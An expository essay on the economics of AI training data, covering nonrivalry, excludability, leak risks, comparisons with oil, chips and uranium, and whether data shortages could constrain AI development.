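# Does data's nonrivalry undermine data-based controls on advanced AI?

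## What nonrival data is and how AI developers use it

Training data is the recorded material, such as text, code, images and samples of human work, from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Many developers can train models on the same material at the same time. In 2024, the academic publisher Wiley licensed scientific texts to the AI company Anthropic, to Amazon's cloud division and to Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) records the deal as non-exclusive. Anthropic and Amazon can each train a model on the full text of the same chemistry paper, whereas a barrel of oil that one company burns is no longer available to any other.

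Economists call data nonrival for this reason, and the property seems to make it harder to steer advanced AI through its data. A data control is any rule or technique that changes who may train on which data, on what terms, or what a developer must show about it. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) argues that such controls could reduce the risks from the most capable models, and it lists nonrivalry first among the obstacles. The worry is that if a government takes the chemistry file away from Amazon, Anthropic still has it, and so does anyone else who made a copy. But this worry mixes up several facts about data, and it assumes that a control is meant to keep data away from everyone.

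### Rivalry and excludability

The standard definitions come from growth economics, and Romer sets them out in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). A good is rival if one party's use of it prevents another's, and nonrival if one party's use leaves as much for everyone else. A good is excludable if its owner can in practice keep others from using it. Romer treats rivalry as purely technological, whereas excludability depends on both technology and law. The code of a computer program is always nonrival, but encryption or a ban on copying can make it excludable.

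Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of good:

| | Others are easy to exclude | Others are hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a barrel of oil | Common-pool resource: an ocean fishery |
| **Nonrival** | Toll good: a news archive behind a paywall | Public good: the text of an open web page |

The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a policy research center, credits this table to the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom. The Ostroms thought of both attributes as matters of degree, and according to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), whether a good is excludable depends on current technology and institutions. So the same data can move from one cell of the table to another. For example, an article behind a login is a toll good until somebody posts it on an open page. Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data, suffered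 a leak of four terabytes, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 硅星人. Unlike the owner of stolen oil, Mercor presumably still had its files, but it had lost the power to decide who else could use them.

Law cannot make data rival, but law and engineering can change who is excluded from it. Controls that withhold data have to work through exclusion, so nonrival data is not necessarily uncontrollable. Nonrivalry still matters to regulators indirectly, because a seller can supply the same data to many buyers, and each new holder is another place from which a copy can leak. Unlike an oil company, which has one fewer barrel after each sale, Wiley had just as much to offer Amazon after licensing its texts to Anthropic. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most training-data licenses are non-exclusive.

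Firms that fear losing ground to competitors, however, may hoard data, even though sharing it would leave them with as much data as before. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) centers on this incentive. Large datasets are also easier to hoard than ideas, because a carmaker can encrypt its driving records and monitor who opens them, whereas engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

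### Four properties that come apart

Hausenloy and colleagues describe data as nonrival, often non-excludable, easy to replicate and increasingly synthesizable. Data can have any one of these properties without the others, and a control may work despite one property but fail because of another.

Data is nonrival only in the sense that using it doesn't use it up, and even that has exceptions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, mentions the differential privacy budget, which caps how much the answers to queries may reveal about the people in a dataset. Each query uses up some of the budget, so one analyst's questions leave room for fewer from the next. Test questions are another exception, since they stop measuring a model's ability once it has trained on them. The advantage that data brings can also be rival even when the data is not. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250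 million over five years in a deal that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list as exclusive, and they observe that exclusivity raises the price.

Nonrivalry is different from low copying costs. Romer concedes that nonrivalry is an idealization, because a design is always stored on a physical object such as paper or a disk, but he argues that reproducing the design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. Many people can also share data without copying it. For example, a hospital could let ten research teams query its records inside a secure system without letting any of them take a copy. Where copying is possible, it makes even honest trade harder, because a buyer has to look at a dataset to judge it, and may then have a perfect copy and no further reason to pay.

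Owners can exclude others from data even when it is easy to copy. Anyone can duplicate an encrypted file, for example, but the copy is useless without the key. Exclusion becomes hard when many people already have a readable copy, or when the owner wants the public to read the data, as most website owners do.

The fourth property is replaceability by synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model or program rather than recorded from people or the world. Restricting access to the original data does not stop a developer from generating a substitute. A developer who cannot get a publisher's algebra exercises, for example, can have a program write new ones and check the answers. But a program cannot generate a record of what happened in a particular hospital last night. Replaceability concerns the supply of data, and it varies a good deal by subject.

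Data that anyone could use may still be useful to only a few. The Center for Growth and Opportunity raises this objection to Jones and Tonetti, whose model lets one firm learn from another firm's data. It cites a survey in which Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg asked engineers and executives how they would build a competitor to Facebook from exported Facebook data. The data contained too little to rebuild Facebook and was too specific to Facebook to be of much use for anything else. General prose and code are probably far less specific, which is part of why so many AI developers want the same web pages. A log of how one company's staff use its in-house software may be more specific, and so less useful to other developers.

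### How data enters a model

Developers build a model in stages and use different data at each. Most leading companies don't publish the details. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so these models make a good example.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and the model repeatedly guesses the next token. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens a little more likely. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage, drawn from a pool of more than 9 trillion made up of web pages, scientific PDFs, program code, mathematical texts and encyclopedia articles. Much of the work was selecting the data. The team collected 238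 million PDFs and kept 108 million, dropping files it could not read properly, near-duplicates, documents with sensitive personal information, and low-quality material. It also discarded the weakest web text and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

The next stage, which the team calls midtraining, was shorter and used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. About 57% of those tokens came from sources the team labels synthetic. For the larger Olmo 3 model, all training through this stage, plus some training on long documents, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips. The later stages took about nine days.

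Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, which might contain example conversations, worked solutions or, in an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large collection of radiological images. Developers often add pairs of better and worse answers, from which the model learns which to prefer. The same report describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model had written. A set that small is easier to share than trillions of tokens because it fits in an email, but it may also be easier to control because there may be only a few people who have it.

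In reinforcement learning on tasks that can be scored, the developer supplies problems and a way to mark the model's answers. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list. The model makes several attempts, a program runs each against a set of tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which every problem had an automatic check like this. The developers therefore didn't need a separate model to predict how good an answer was, and they avoided the errors such a model would introduce. The data in this kind of training consists of the problems and their marking schemes, so nobody needs to have written solutions.

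Retrieval happens after training, when someone uses the system. The software finds relevant documents in a database or on the web and adds them to the model's input along with the user's question, which keeps answers current without more pretraining. The documents do not change the model's weights. If the system loses access to the database, it can no longer retrieve them, whereas a model trained on a document keeps what it learned even if everyone deletes the file.

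### Who handles data on the way

The data supply chain starts with producers, such as people who post online, journalists, scientists and companies that publish reports. Aggregators gather their work in bulk, mostly with crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Aggregators include large technology firms and organizations like Common Crawl, which collects pages for anyone to use. Not all crawlers follow the same rules. The one that fetched PDFs for Olmo 3 identified itself by name, did not bypass paywalls and obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states what crawlers may take.

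Vendors sell AI developers data that web crawlers cannot find. A few years ago, this was mostly labels for pictures and text. 硅星人 reports that vendors now build tasks, simulated workplaces and automatic graders for reinforcement learning, and that a single record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. Vendors also hire experts. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In Romer's terms, an hour of a lawyer's time is rival, but the graded answers it produces are nonrival. A control could target either the experts' time or the resulting data. Data that is valuable only while people keep producing it raises separate problems.

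One vendor may supply several competitors. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and companies that build general-purpose models provided about 91% of its $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. This doesn't show whether Mercor sells these customers the same datasets, and commissioned work may well go to only one buyer.

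Developers, at the end of the chain, clean and mix the data they have crawled, bought and generated, then train on it. Outsiders rarely see the final mix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that disclosure about training data is limited and inconsistent, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

### What a data control may be for

A control that successfully cuts off one company's access to a dataset may still not achieve its aim if others have copies. Proposals for data controls have at least six aims, and those copies matter much more for some aims than for others.

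| Aim | What the control tries to change | Why copies or substitutes elsewhere may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI in general | How much useful data any developer can get | Another large body of text may do as well |
| Deny one dangerous ability | Access to a narrow body of material, such as methods for enhancing a pathogen | A single leaked copy may be enough |
| Deny one actor | What a particular company or country can obtain | A third party may pass the data on |
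| Shape a model's behavior | What a cooperating developer includes and leaves out | Other developers' copies do not alter this developer's model |
| Pay or obey data owners | The terms on which developers use the work | A copy elsewhere does not cancel a debt |
| Give regulators sight of training | What developers must record and disclose | The record concerns what a developer used, whoever else has it |

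Hausenloy and colleagues hope that limits on data could restrain the growth of models, since developers who add computing power also need more data to make the best use of it. They also want developers to filter out harmful material and report their datasets to an auditor, and they want vendors to verify their customers' identities. Nonrivalry could undermine the limits on data without affecting the reporting rule.

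American vendors' sales to Chinese developers show how far the aims can diverge. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A government that wants to hold back Chinese labs has an obvious reason to care about those sales. A government that wants to slow AI everywhere would gain little from stopping them if the vendors kept selling to American labs. A publisher who wants payment would mainly care whether the buyer had a license.

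## How controlling data differs from controlling oil, uranium or chips

An oil exporter can pressure a customer by refusing to sell, because the customer burns each delivery and soon needs another. A publisher that refuses to renew an AI developer's license has much less leverage, because the developer may already have all the data it needs on disk.

### A stock that use depletes

The American economist Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 what an exhaustible stock is worth to its owner. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $20 to extract, so the owner clears $50. If the owner pumps it today and invests the money at 5%, the $50 becomes $52.50 in a year. Leaving the barrel in the ground is equally attractive only if next year's price, net of extraction cost, is also $52.50. If owners expect more than that, they hold oil back, which pushes today's price up. If they expect less, they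 pump faster and push it down. The market settles only when owners expect the net price to rise at the rate of interest, which is Hotelling's rule:

net price in year t = net price today × (1 + r)^t

Here r is the interest rate. At 5%, the $50 doubles in about 14 years.

Real oil prices haven't followed such a smooth path, partly because companies keep finding new fields and cheaper ways to drill. But the reasoning explains where the $50 comes from. An owner who sells a barrel today can't sell it later, and so wants compensation for giving it up, even where pumping costs almost nothing. The reasoning also helps explain the owner's power, because customers use up what they buy and have to come back. If one large exporter stops selling, the others can fill the gap only by running down their own reserves sooner, and they want payment for that.

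A data owner still has all its data after a sale, so it has no reason to save any for next year. It can charge more than the trivial cost of copying only if it can stop others from supplying copies. Jones and Tonetti encountered this problem when they tried to model a competitive market for data. A trader who could buy and sell at the going price would buy one copy and resell it without limit, so they had to assume a single intermediary instead. A developer that already has a publisher's archive can train on it again next year whatever the publisher decides, so a refusal to sell hurts only those who lack a copy or need newer material.

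### What firms lose by hoarding data

Jones and Tonetti's model shows what an economy can lose when firms keep nonrival data to themselves. Each firm makes its own variety of a product, say a self-driving car, and its output is

Y = D^η × L

where L is labor, D is the data the firm trains on, and η (eta) measures how much data matters. Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06, from a rough guess that data makes up no more than about 5% of the economy. If the firm doubles its workforce and keeps the same data, output doubles, because the same trained software can drive a thousand cars or two thousand. If it doubles its data as well, output rises by a factor of 2^1.06, or about 2.08. Economists call this increasing returns: doubling every input more than doubles the output. A refinery gets nothing similar, since twice as many workers can't make twice as much gasoline from the same crude.

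In Jones and Tonetti's model, data is a by-product of sales. Each firm learns from its own customers and from a bundle of data sold by other firms, and the same bundle can go to every firm at once. If a thousand carmakers share their data, each learns from the drivers of all thousand. Jones and Tonetti compare this to every auto worker being able to use the whole industry's machinery at the same time.

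Firms nonetheless hold most of their data back, because competitors who know more about a firm are likelier to displace it. In the numerical example, a firm that sold all its data would face a 20% chance of displacement each year, or an expected life of five years. Its owners care a great deal about that. The public cares much less, since a new firm takes over the product and people can still buy it. Consumers who owned the data would sell far more of it, even though they dislike losing privacy. The 2019 working paper gives these results:

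| Who decides | Share of data sold to other firms | Welfare, compared with the best case |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner (the best case) | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 92.5% |
| The law bans data sales | 0% | 39.6% |

A welfare figure of 92.5% means that people are as well off as they would be in the best case if they consumed 7.5% less. Jones and Tonetti's March 2020 slides give somewhat lower figures for the last three rows (98.9%, 89.2% and 34.3%) but the same ranking. In the published version, according to the American Economic Association (2020), firms sell competitors a quarter of the data that consumers would sell. Jones and Tonetti offer the numbers to illustrate the forces at work and warn against reading them as measurements of the US economy.

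In the model, cutting the share of data sold from 56% to 13% lowers welfare by 7.5%, while cutting it from 13% to zero lowers welfare by more than half. The economy has many firms, so even a small share of everyone else's data is far more than any firm collects alone. This suggests that a government trying to slow AI by restricting data sharing would achieve little unless it stopped nearly all sharing, at least if developers can learn from one another's data as easily as firms do in the model.

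When a government rations oil, other users can have the barrels that one user goes without, but when it keeps a dataset from a developer, nobody else gets more data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, privacy is the only benefit of a ban, because none of the data is dangerous to train on, so their figures can't show whether a safety control is worthwhile. The figures do suggest that broad controls on useful data cause large economic losses. Controlling one hazardous file that few firms have any use for may cause very little loss.

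Hoarding also shows that nonrival data can be excludable, since an owner can't hoard what everyone else can get. Jones and Tonetti's model alone doesn't establish this, because it assumes that firms can choose how much data to sell. But their article *Consumers should own their data* gives a real example in Tesla, which collects data from its customers' driving and uses it to develop its own self-driving software. Tesla has good reason to keep that data from Waymo. However, a company's self-interest works against a control when a regulator wants it to withhold data that it would rather sell, as with the American vendors that supply Chinese labs.

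### What makes chips easier to control

AI chips are rival, like oil, but they aren't used up the way oil is, and a chip can run for years. The case for controlling them rests on how companies make and use them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power, or compute, is a better point of intervention than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated. Data does worse on all four counts, though how much worse depends on the data.

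Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024). A data center of that size is hard to hide because it draws so much power, but the training text can fit on a few hard drives. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, for example, come to about 24 terabytes at roughly four characters per token. The holder can also encrypt the files or send them through covert channels, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out.

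Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop a shipment at a port. Sastry and colleagues consider access to data much more difficult to restrict, while Jones and Tonetti call data highly excludable in their 2020 slides. Both claims can be right because they concern different data. Sastry and colleagues mean inputs that developers can easily share, and the web text used to train most models is already public. Jones and Tonetti's example is driving data, which each carmaker gathers and keeps for itself.

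The total compute used in a training run is easy to calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Tokens are just as easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to what a model will learn. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model with trillions of weights, trained only on Shakespeare, that might never be able to reason about designing a chemical weapon. For that task, a few pages of relevant chemistry would presumably matter more than another library of plays, and Gupta and colleagues note that models are especially likely to memorize unusual documents.

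Very few companies, at some steps just one, control the design and manufacture of advanced chips, while text comes from everyone who writes. Parts of the data supply chain are fairly concentrated, though. Many developers start from Common Crawl's archive of web pages, and specialized vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI supply labeled data to many of the largest labs.

Chips also have a weakness as a control point, because the same chip can train a translation tool or a model that designs toxins. Heim and colleagues concede that compute controls may suit small specialized models badly. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A compute limit low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. The training data for such a model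 is specific to its purpose, so a data control may be able to target the dangerous model without restricting the harmless ones.

### One leak can be enough

Nuclear inspectors can look for missing uranium by measuring it, because material that goes into a plant must either come out again or still be there. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough that someone might make a bomb from it, and a loss of that size ought to show up in the accounts. Copying a dataset removes nothing from the owner's inventory, so this kind of accounting wouldn't reveal the theft. The thief can also make more copies of the dataset, whereas someone who steals uranium has only the amount taken.

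Suppose 20 organizations hold a hazardous dataset, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it. Over five years that makes 100 chances for a leak, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After a single leak, copies could reach everyone who wants one. Now suppose the same organizations held equal shares of a stock of chips, with the same yearly risk that thieves would take an organization's entire share. Over five years the thieves would get about 5% of the chips on average, because each theft would give them only one organization's share.

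The chance of containment depends heavily on the number of holders and how long the data must stay secret. Ten holders would have about a 61% chance of keeping the dataset contained for five years, as would 20 holders who halved their yearly risk. The original 20 have an 82% chance of avoiding a leak for one year, but under 2% for 20 years. A control may therefore succeed if it only has to prevent a leak for a year, perhaps while someone develops a vaccine, even though permanent secrecy would almost certainly fail.

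In practice, the holders' risks aren't independent, because organizations that use the same software can fall to the same attack. For a given yearly risk per holder, this improves the odds of containment. If the 20 holders always leaked together or not at all, they would have a 95% chance of going five years without a leak. A thief may also keep the file or sell it to a single buyer, who may lack the skill or equipment to use it.

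### When data becomes partly rival

Some data can lose its value, whereas every copy in the example stays equally valuable forever. Test questions, for instance, stop working as a test once models have trained on them. If a regulator's questions about pathogen design reach the open web, crawlers will copy them into many companies' training data.

Something similar can happen to web text on a larger scale. Developers use it to train models, people publish the models' output, and later crawls collect that output along with human writing. Hausenloy and colleagues mention the risk of model collapse, a decline in quality that researchers have found when models are repeatedly trained on generated text. To that extent, using web text to train one generation of models worsens the supply for the next.

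Some data goes stale. Last month's traffic reports are of little use for routing today's deliveries, and Jones and Tonetti assume in their model that all data expires every period. Staleness limits the damage from a leak much as rivalry would, since a thief has to keep stealing to stay current. It isn't strictly rivalry, though, because the reports would go out of date even if nobody read them. Instructions for making a toxin stay useful for a long time, so staleness does little to limit the damage if they leak.

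Commercial data can also lose value when a competitor has it. *Data sales and data dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025) models this effect. Suppose two producers compete to sell the same good. Each unit costs them 1 to make without the data and less with it, say 0.80. If only one producer has the data, it can charge just under 1, take all the customers and keep almost 0.20 on each unit. If both have it, they undercut each other down to 0.80 and neither makes a profit. So the more producers already have the data, the less the next one will pay for it.

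A data seller can't credibly promise early buyers that few others will get the data. It could rename the file, combine some variables or add a little noise before reselling it, and a buyer would struggle to prove that the new dataset was equivalent to the old one. Buyers foresee this and offer less from the start. Under Hotelling's rule, an oil owner can profit by holding back some of the stock, whereas a data seller is always tempted to sell one more copy and so competes with its own future sales.

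Liu and colleagues find that subscriptions recover much of the lost revenue, because a seller whose customers pay each period loses revenue as soon as it dilutes their advantage. They examined more than 3,000 products on Datarade, an online data marketplace. Sellers offered a subscription for over 80% of them and a one-time purchase for 64%, with many offering both.

Commercial incentives give regulators some help. A buyer who has paid for exclusivity will want to prevent leaks, and a seller can cut a subscriber off from updates. But only the profit from the data is rival. Someone who wants pathogen data to cause harm loses nothing when others have it too, so the commercial motive for secrecy may do little to protect the most dangerous data.

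### Inspecting data can mean copying it

Data is harder for a buyer to try out than oil or chips, because looking at it can amount to copying it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962. A buyer of oil can test a cupful, which is representative of the tank but of no use without the rest, and a buyer of chips can run a few and return them. To check every record in a dataset for errors and duplicates, the buyer's computer has to receive every record, and it can save copies that remain after the buyer returns the file.

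Sellers can show a sample, but they choose it, and the rest of the data may be worse. They can also run the buyer's software on their own machines and release only a score, such as how much a small model improves after training on the data. The score reveals far less of the data, but the seller still has to make sure that the software doesn't leak records, and the buyer has to trust the seller to deliver the data it tested.

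Regulators have the same problem. If reporting duties require a developer to show its training data to an auditor, and the auditor keeps a copy, one more organization can leak it, whereas inspecting a warehouse of chips doesn't create more chips. In the invented example, five inspectorates with copies would raise the number of holders from 20 to 25 and lower the chance of containing the data for five years from 37% to 28%.

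### The dispute over data as a control point

Sastry and colleagues regard data, algorithms and trained models as inherently difficult to control. Hausenloy and colleagues largely agree about data. They cite nonrivalry and easy copying, and add that holders can conceal what they have and that attackers can poison training data by planting harmful material on pages that crawlers collect. They still propose five controls, which is reasonably consistent with this view because only two mainly restrict access to data: better security for datasets, and checks by vendors on their customers. Filtering, reporting and scanning for canary tokens (marker strings that identify documents a developer should leave out) concern what developers do with data they can already get.

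Hausenloy and colleagues think data is worth the trouble of controlling because dangerous material can be removed before a model learns from it. Compute controls limit a developer's resources regardless of what the model learns, and evaluations come after training, when the model may already have a dangerous ability. Their main doubt concerns synthetic data. If a developer's models lack a dangerous ability, they should be unable to generate data that teaches it. But a developer outside the rules could secretly generate such data and share it, so other models could gain the ability even if one company filters its own data.

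Gupta and colleagues go further and want to put data at the center of AI regulation. They criticize rules that single out models by size or training compute. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million weights, scored 81.7 on a standard test of picking out objects in images, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. On another image test, researchers raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year while cutting the required computation by 42%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that once a model is large enough to be fluent, better data is likely to improve it more than extra size. They add that existing laws cover classified documents, personal information and images of child sexual abuse, so regulators could begin there without inventing new categories of model.

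Most of this evidence shows that data matters, but not that anyone can control it. The images in the UniLSeg comparison come from RefCOCO, a dataset so widely used that no regulator could now withdraw it. The legal argument seems stronger, at least for material that is already illegal to possess.

Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge a difficulty for their own proposal, which is that a model can combine harmless sources into something that none of them contains. In their example, a system works out how to build a toy rocket from introductory physics and chemistry textbooks, neither of which a sensible filter would remove. They assume that powerful models can't reason without memorizing data, and that researchers are still far from shrinking training sets to a few essential examples. They write that their argument should be reconsidered if either assumption fails. Models have become much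 better at reasoning since 2024, which makes removing individual documents a less reliable control.

Caputo expects less from data controls in general and doubts that data will be the main obstacle to progress, especially as developers learn to generate more of it. But if a risky ability turns out to require specialized data, regulating that data could be quite effective. Caputo sketches two versions. In one, a developer that trains on more than a set amount of data, or on sensitive kinds such as biological data, might have to report this and submit the model for testing. In the other, a government or private body could hold the sensitive data and open it only to vetted researchers, as tiered-access schemes for pathogen data would. The reporting rule could still work after a leak, because a developer that trained on a leaked copy would have to report it. A restricted archive would lose most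 of its purpose after a leak, and would have little purpose to begin with if developers could find or generate a good substitute.

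## Whether training data can run out

Training doesn't use text up, so every AI developer can train on the same 300 trillion tokens. Developers can still run short of text their models haven't seen, because none of them can get another 300 trillion tokens like those. If useful text became scarce, every developer would slow down without any government having to find and lock up the copies, so scarcity looks like a brake on AI in general.

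### How much text there is

The figure of 300 trillion comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used to build AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public text written by people is good enough to train on. They started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their median is higher, at 510 trillion, because they simulated the uncertainty in each number. They then cut the total, judging that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on, and multiplied the result by up to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once. They gave a 90% chance that the usable stock lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens.

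The largest training datasets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would bring them to about 330 trillion tokens (10 × 2.4^4). Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

Epoch had already revised this forecast once. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could serve as well as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. They also found that repeating text did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The estimate grew because developers had learned to get more out of the text they had, and it could grow again for the same reason.

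Later views differ on whether the shortage has arrived. Elon Musk claimed that AI companies had already exhausted human training data in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that training datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year and that developers could plausibly exhaust general public text before 2027. It still expected them to have enough data to keep scaling until 2030, thanks to images, video and synthetic data. Several papers from 2026 treat the shortage as a fact. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (June 2026), for instance, calls pretraining "now data-constrained" in its conclusion.

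Documented training runs are much smaller than the forecast implies. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought the largest datasets to nearly 60 trillion tokens by 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, describes training on 22 trillion tokens for the smaller models and about 15 trillion for the largest. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, so at most about 12 trillion came from people. Leading companies may use far more, since most don't publish the figure. Caputo noticed a similar gap in 2025, when leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion tokens, yet several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. The best text may be much scarcer than the total suggests, or those companies may have reached the point where more text of any kind helps less than they hoped.

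Regulators could do little to worsen an existing shortage of general text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers use for pretraining quadruples. If every website shut out AI companies tomorrow, a developer with a full archive would have only about 3% less text after a year than it would have had otherwise. To reduce the supply much further, a government would have to get developers to delete text they already hold.

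### What a shortage does to a model

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts the next token with a number called the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that this formula fitted the results:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the penalties for using too small a model and for training on too few tokens. A is 406.4 and B is 410.7.

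The team tested its conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives such a model a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16, which bring the total loss to 1.94. Halving the data multiplies the data penalty by 2^0.28, or about 1.21, and raises the total loss by 1.8%, to 1.97. The model's uncertainty about the next token rises from the equivalent of a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens to a choice among 7.2.

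Halving the data has a mild effect on loss, but small differences in loss can matter. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Under the formula, its loss is about 3% higher than Chinchilla's. On a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Halving Chinchilla's data might therefore lower its score by a few points, though loss and exam scores are only loosely related.

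A developer can also make up for missing text by building a bigger model. To offset halving the data, Chinchilla would need about five times as many parameters and about two and a half times as much training compute. This remedy has a limit, because extra size can at most remove the size penalty of 0.08. By the formula, no model is large enough to compensate for losing more than about three quarters of Chinchilla's data. Villalobos and colleagues found a similar plateau when they fixed the supply at 300 trillion tokens. Enlarging the model brought gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute, after which further enlargement added very little.

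Many recent models have data to spare in this sense. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by their training tokens per parameter. A ratio of about 20 gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run. For a model of that size trained on that much data, Hoffmann's formula implies that halving the data would raise the loss by only about 0.9%. It also implies that a model about 38% larger could match the original with half the data, though it would need about 38% more compute for each answer. A moderate data shortage might therefore first raise the cost of running models.

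These figures are rough, especially for Llama 3, whose ratio of training data to model size is far from those of the runs used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the original experiments well but predicts losses less accurately the further compute goes beyond the fitted range. The formula also assumes that every token is new.

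### Using the same text again

The simplest response to a data shortage is to train on the same text more than once. To measure how useful repeated tokens are, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). One of the largest was trained on 44 billion tokens four times over. Its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of an otherwise identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

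Muennighoff and colleagues summarized their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. R* was about 15 in the experiments. For four passes over 10 trillion tokens, R is 3 and the bracket is about 0.18, so the formula gives 10 + 150 × 0.18, or about 37 trillion tokens. This is close to the 40 trillion the developer has processed, so very little has been lost to repetition.

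| Passes over 10 trillion tokens | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2 | 20 trillion | 19.7 trillion |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 105 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 149 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 160 trillion |

The last row is a ceiling, since by this formula no amount of rereading makes 10 trillion tokens worth more than 160 trillion. The formula also overstates the value of very many passes, because it assumes that further passes never do harm. Some of the models that reread their text dozens of times got worse at predicting new text because they had started to memorize their training data, a problem known as overfitting.

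More recent measurements are less favorable to repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new data. But when models trained on the same billion tokens four times, the average repeated token was worth 81% of a fresh one for a small model and only 59% for a billion-parameter model. If those values held for 10 trillion tokens, four passes would be worth 28 to 34 trillion fresh tokens, which is less than 37 trillion but still much more than 10 trillion. With the dataset fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 to 4 as the models grew from 127 million to 2 billion parameters.

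*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that scarce data hurts larger models more. Hoffmann's formula can't represent this because it adds the same data penalty regardless of model size. The estimate of 1.8% for halving the data may therefore be too low for a very large model trained repeatedly on the same text.

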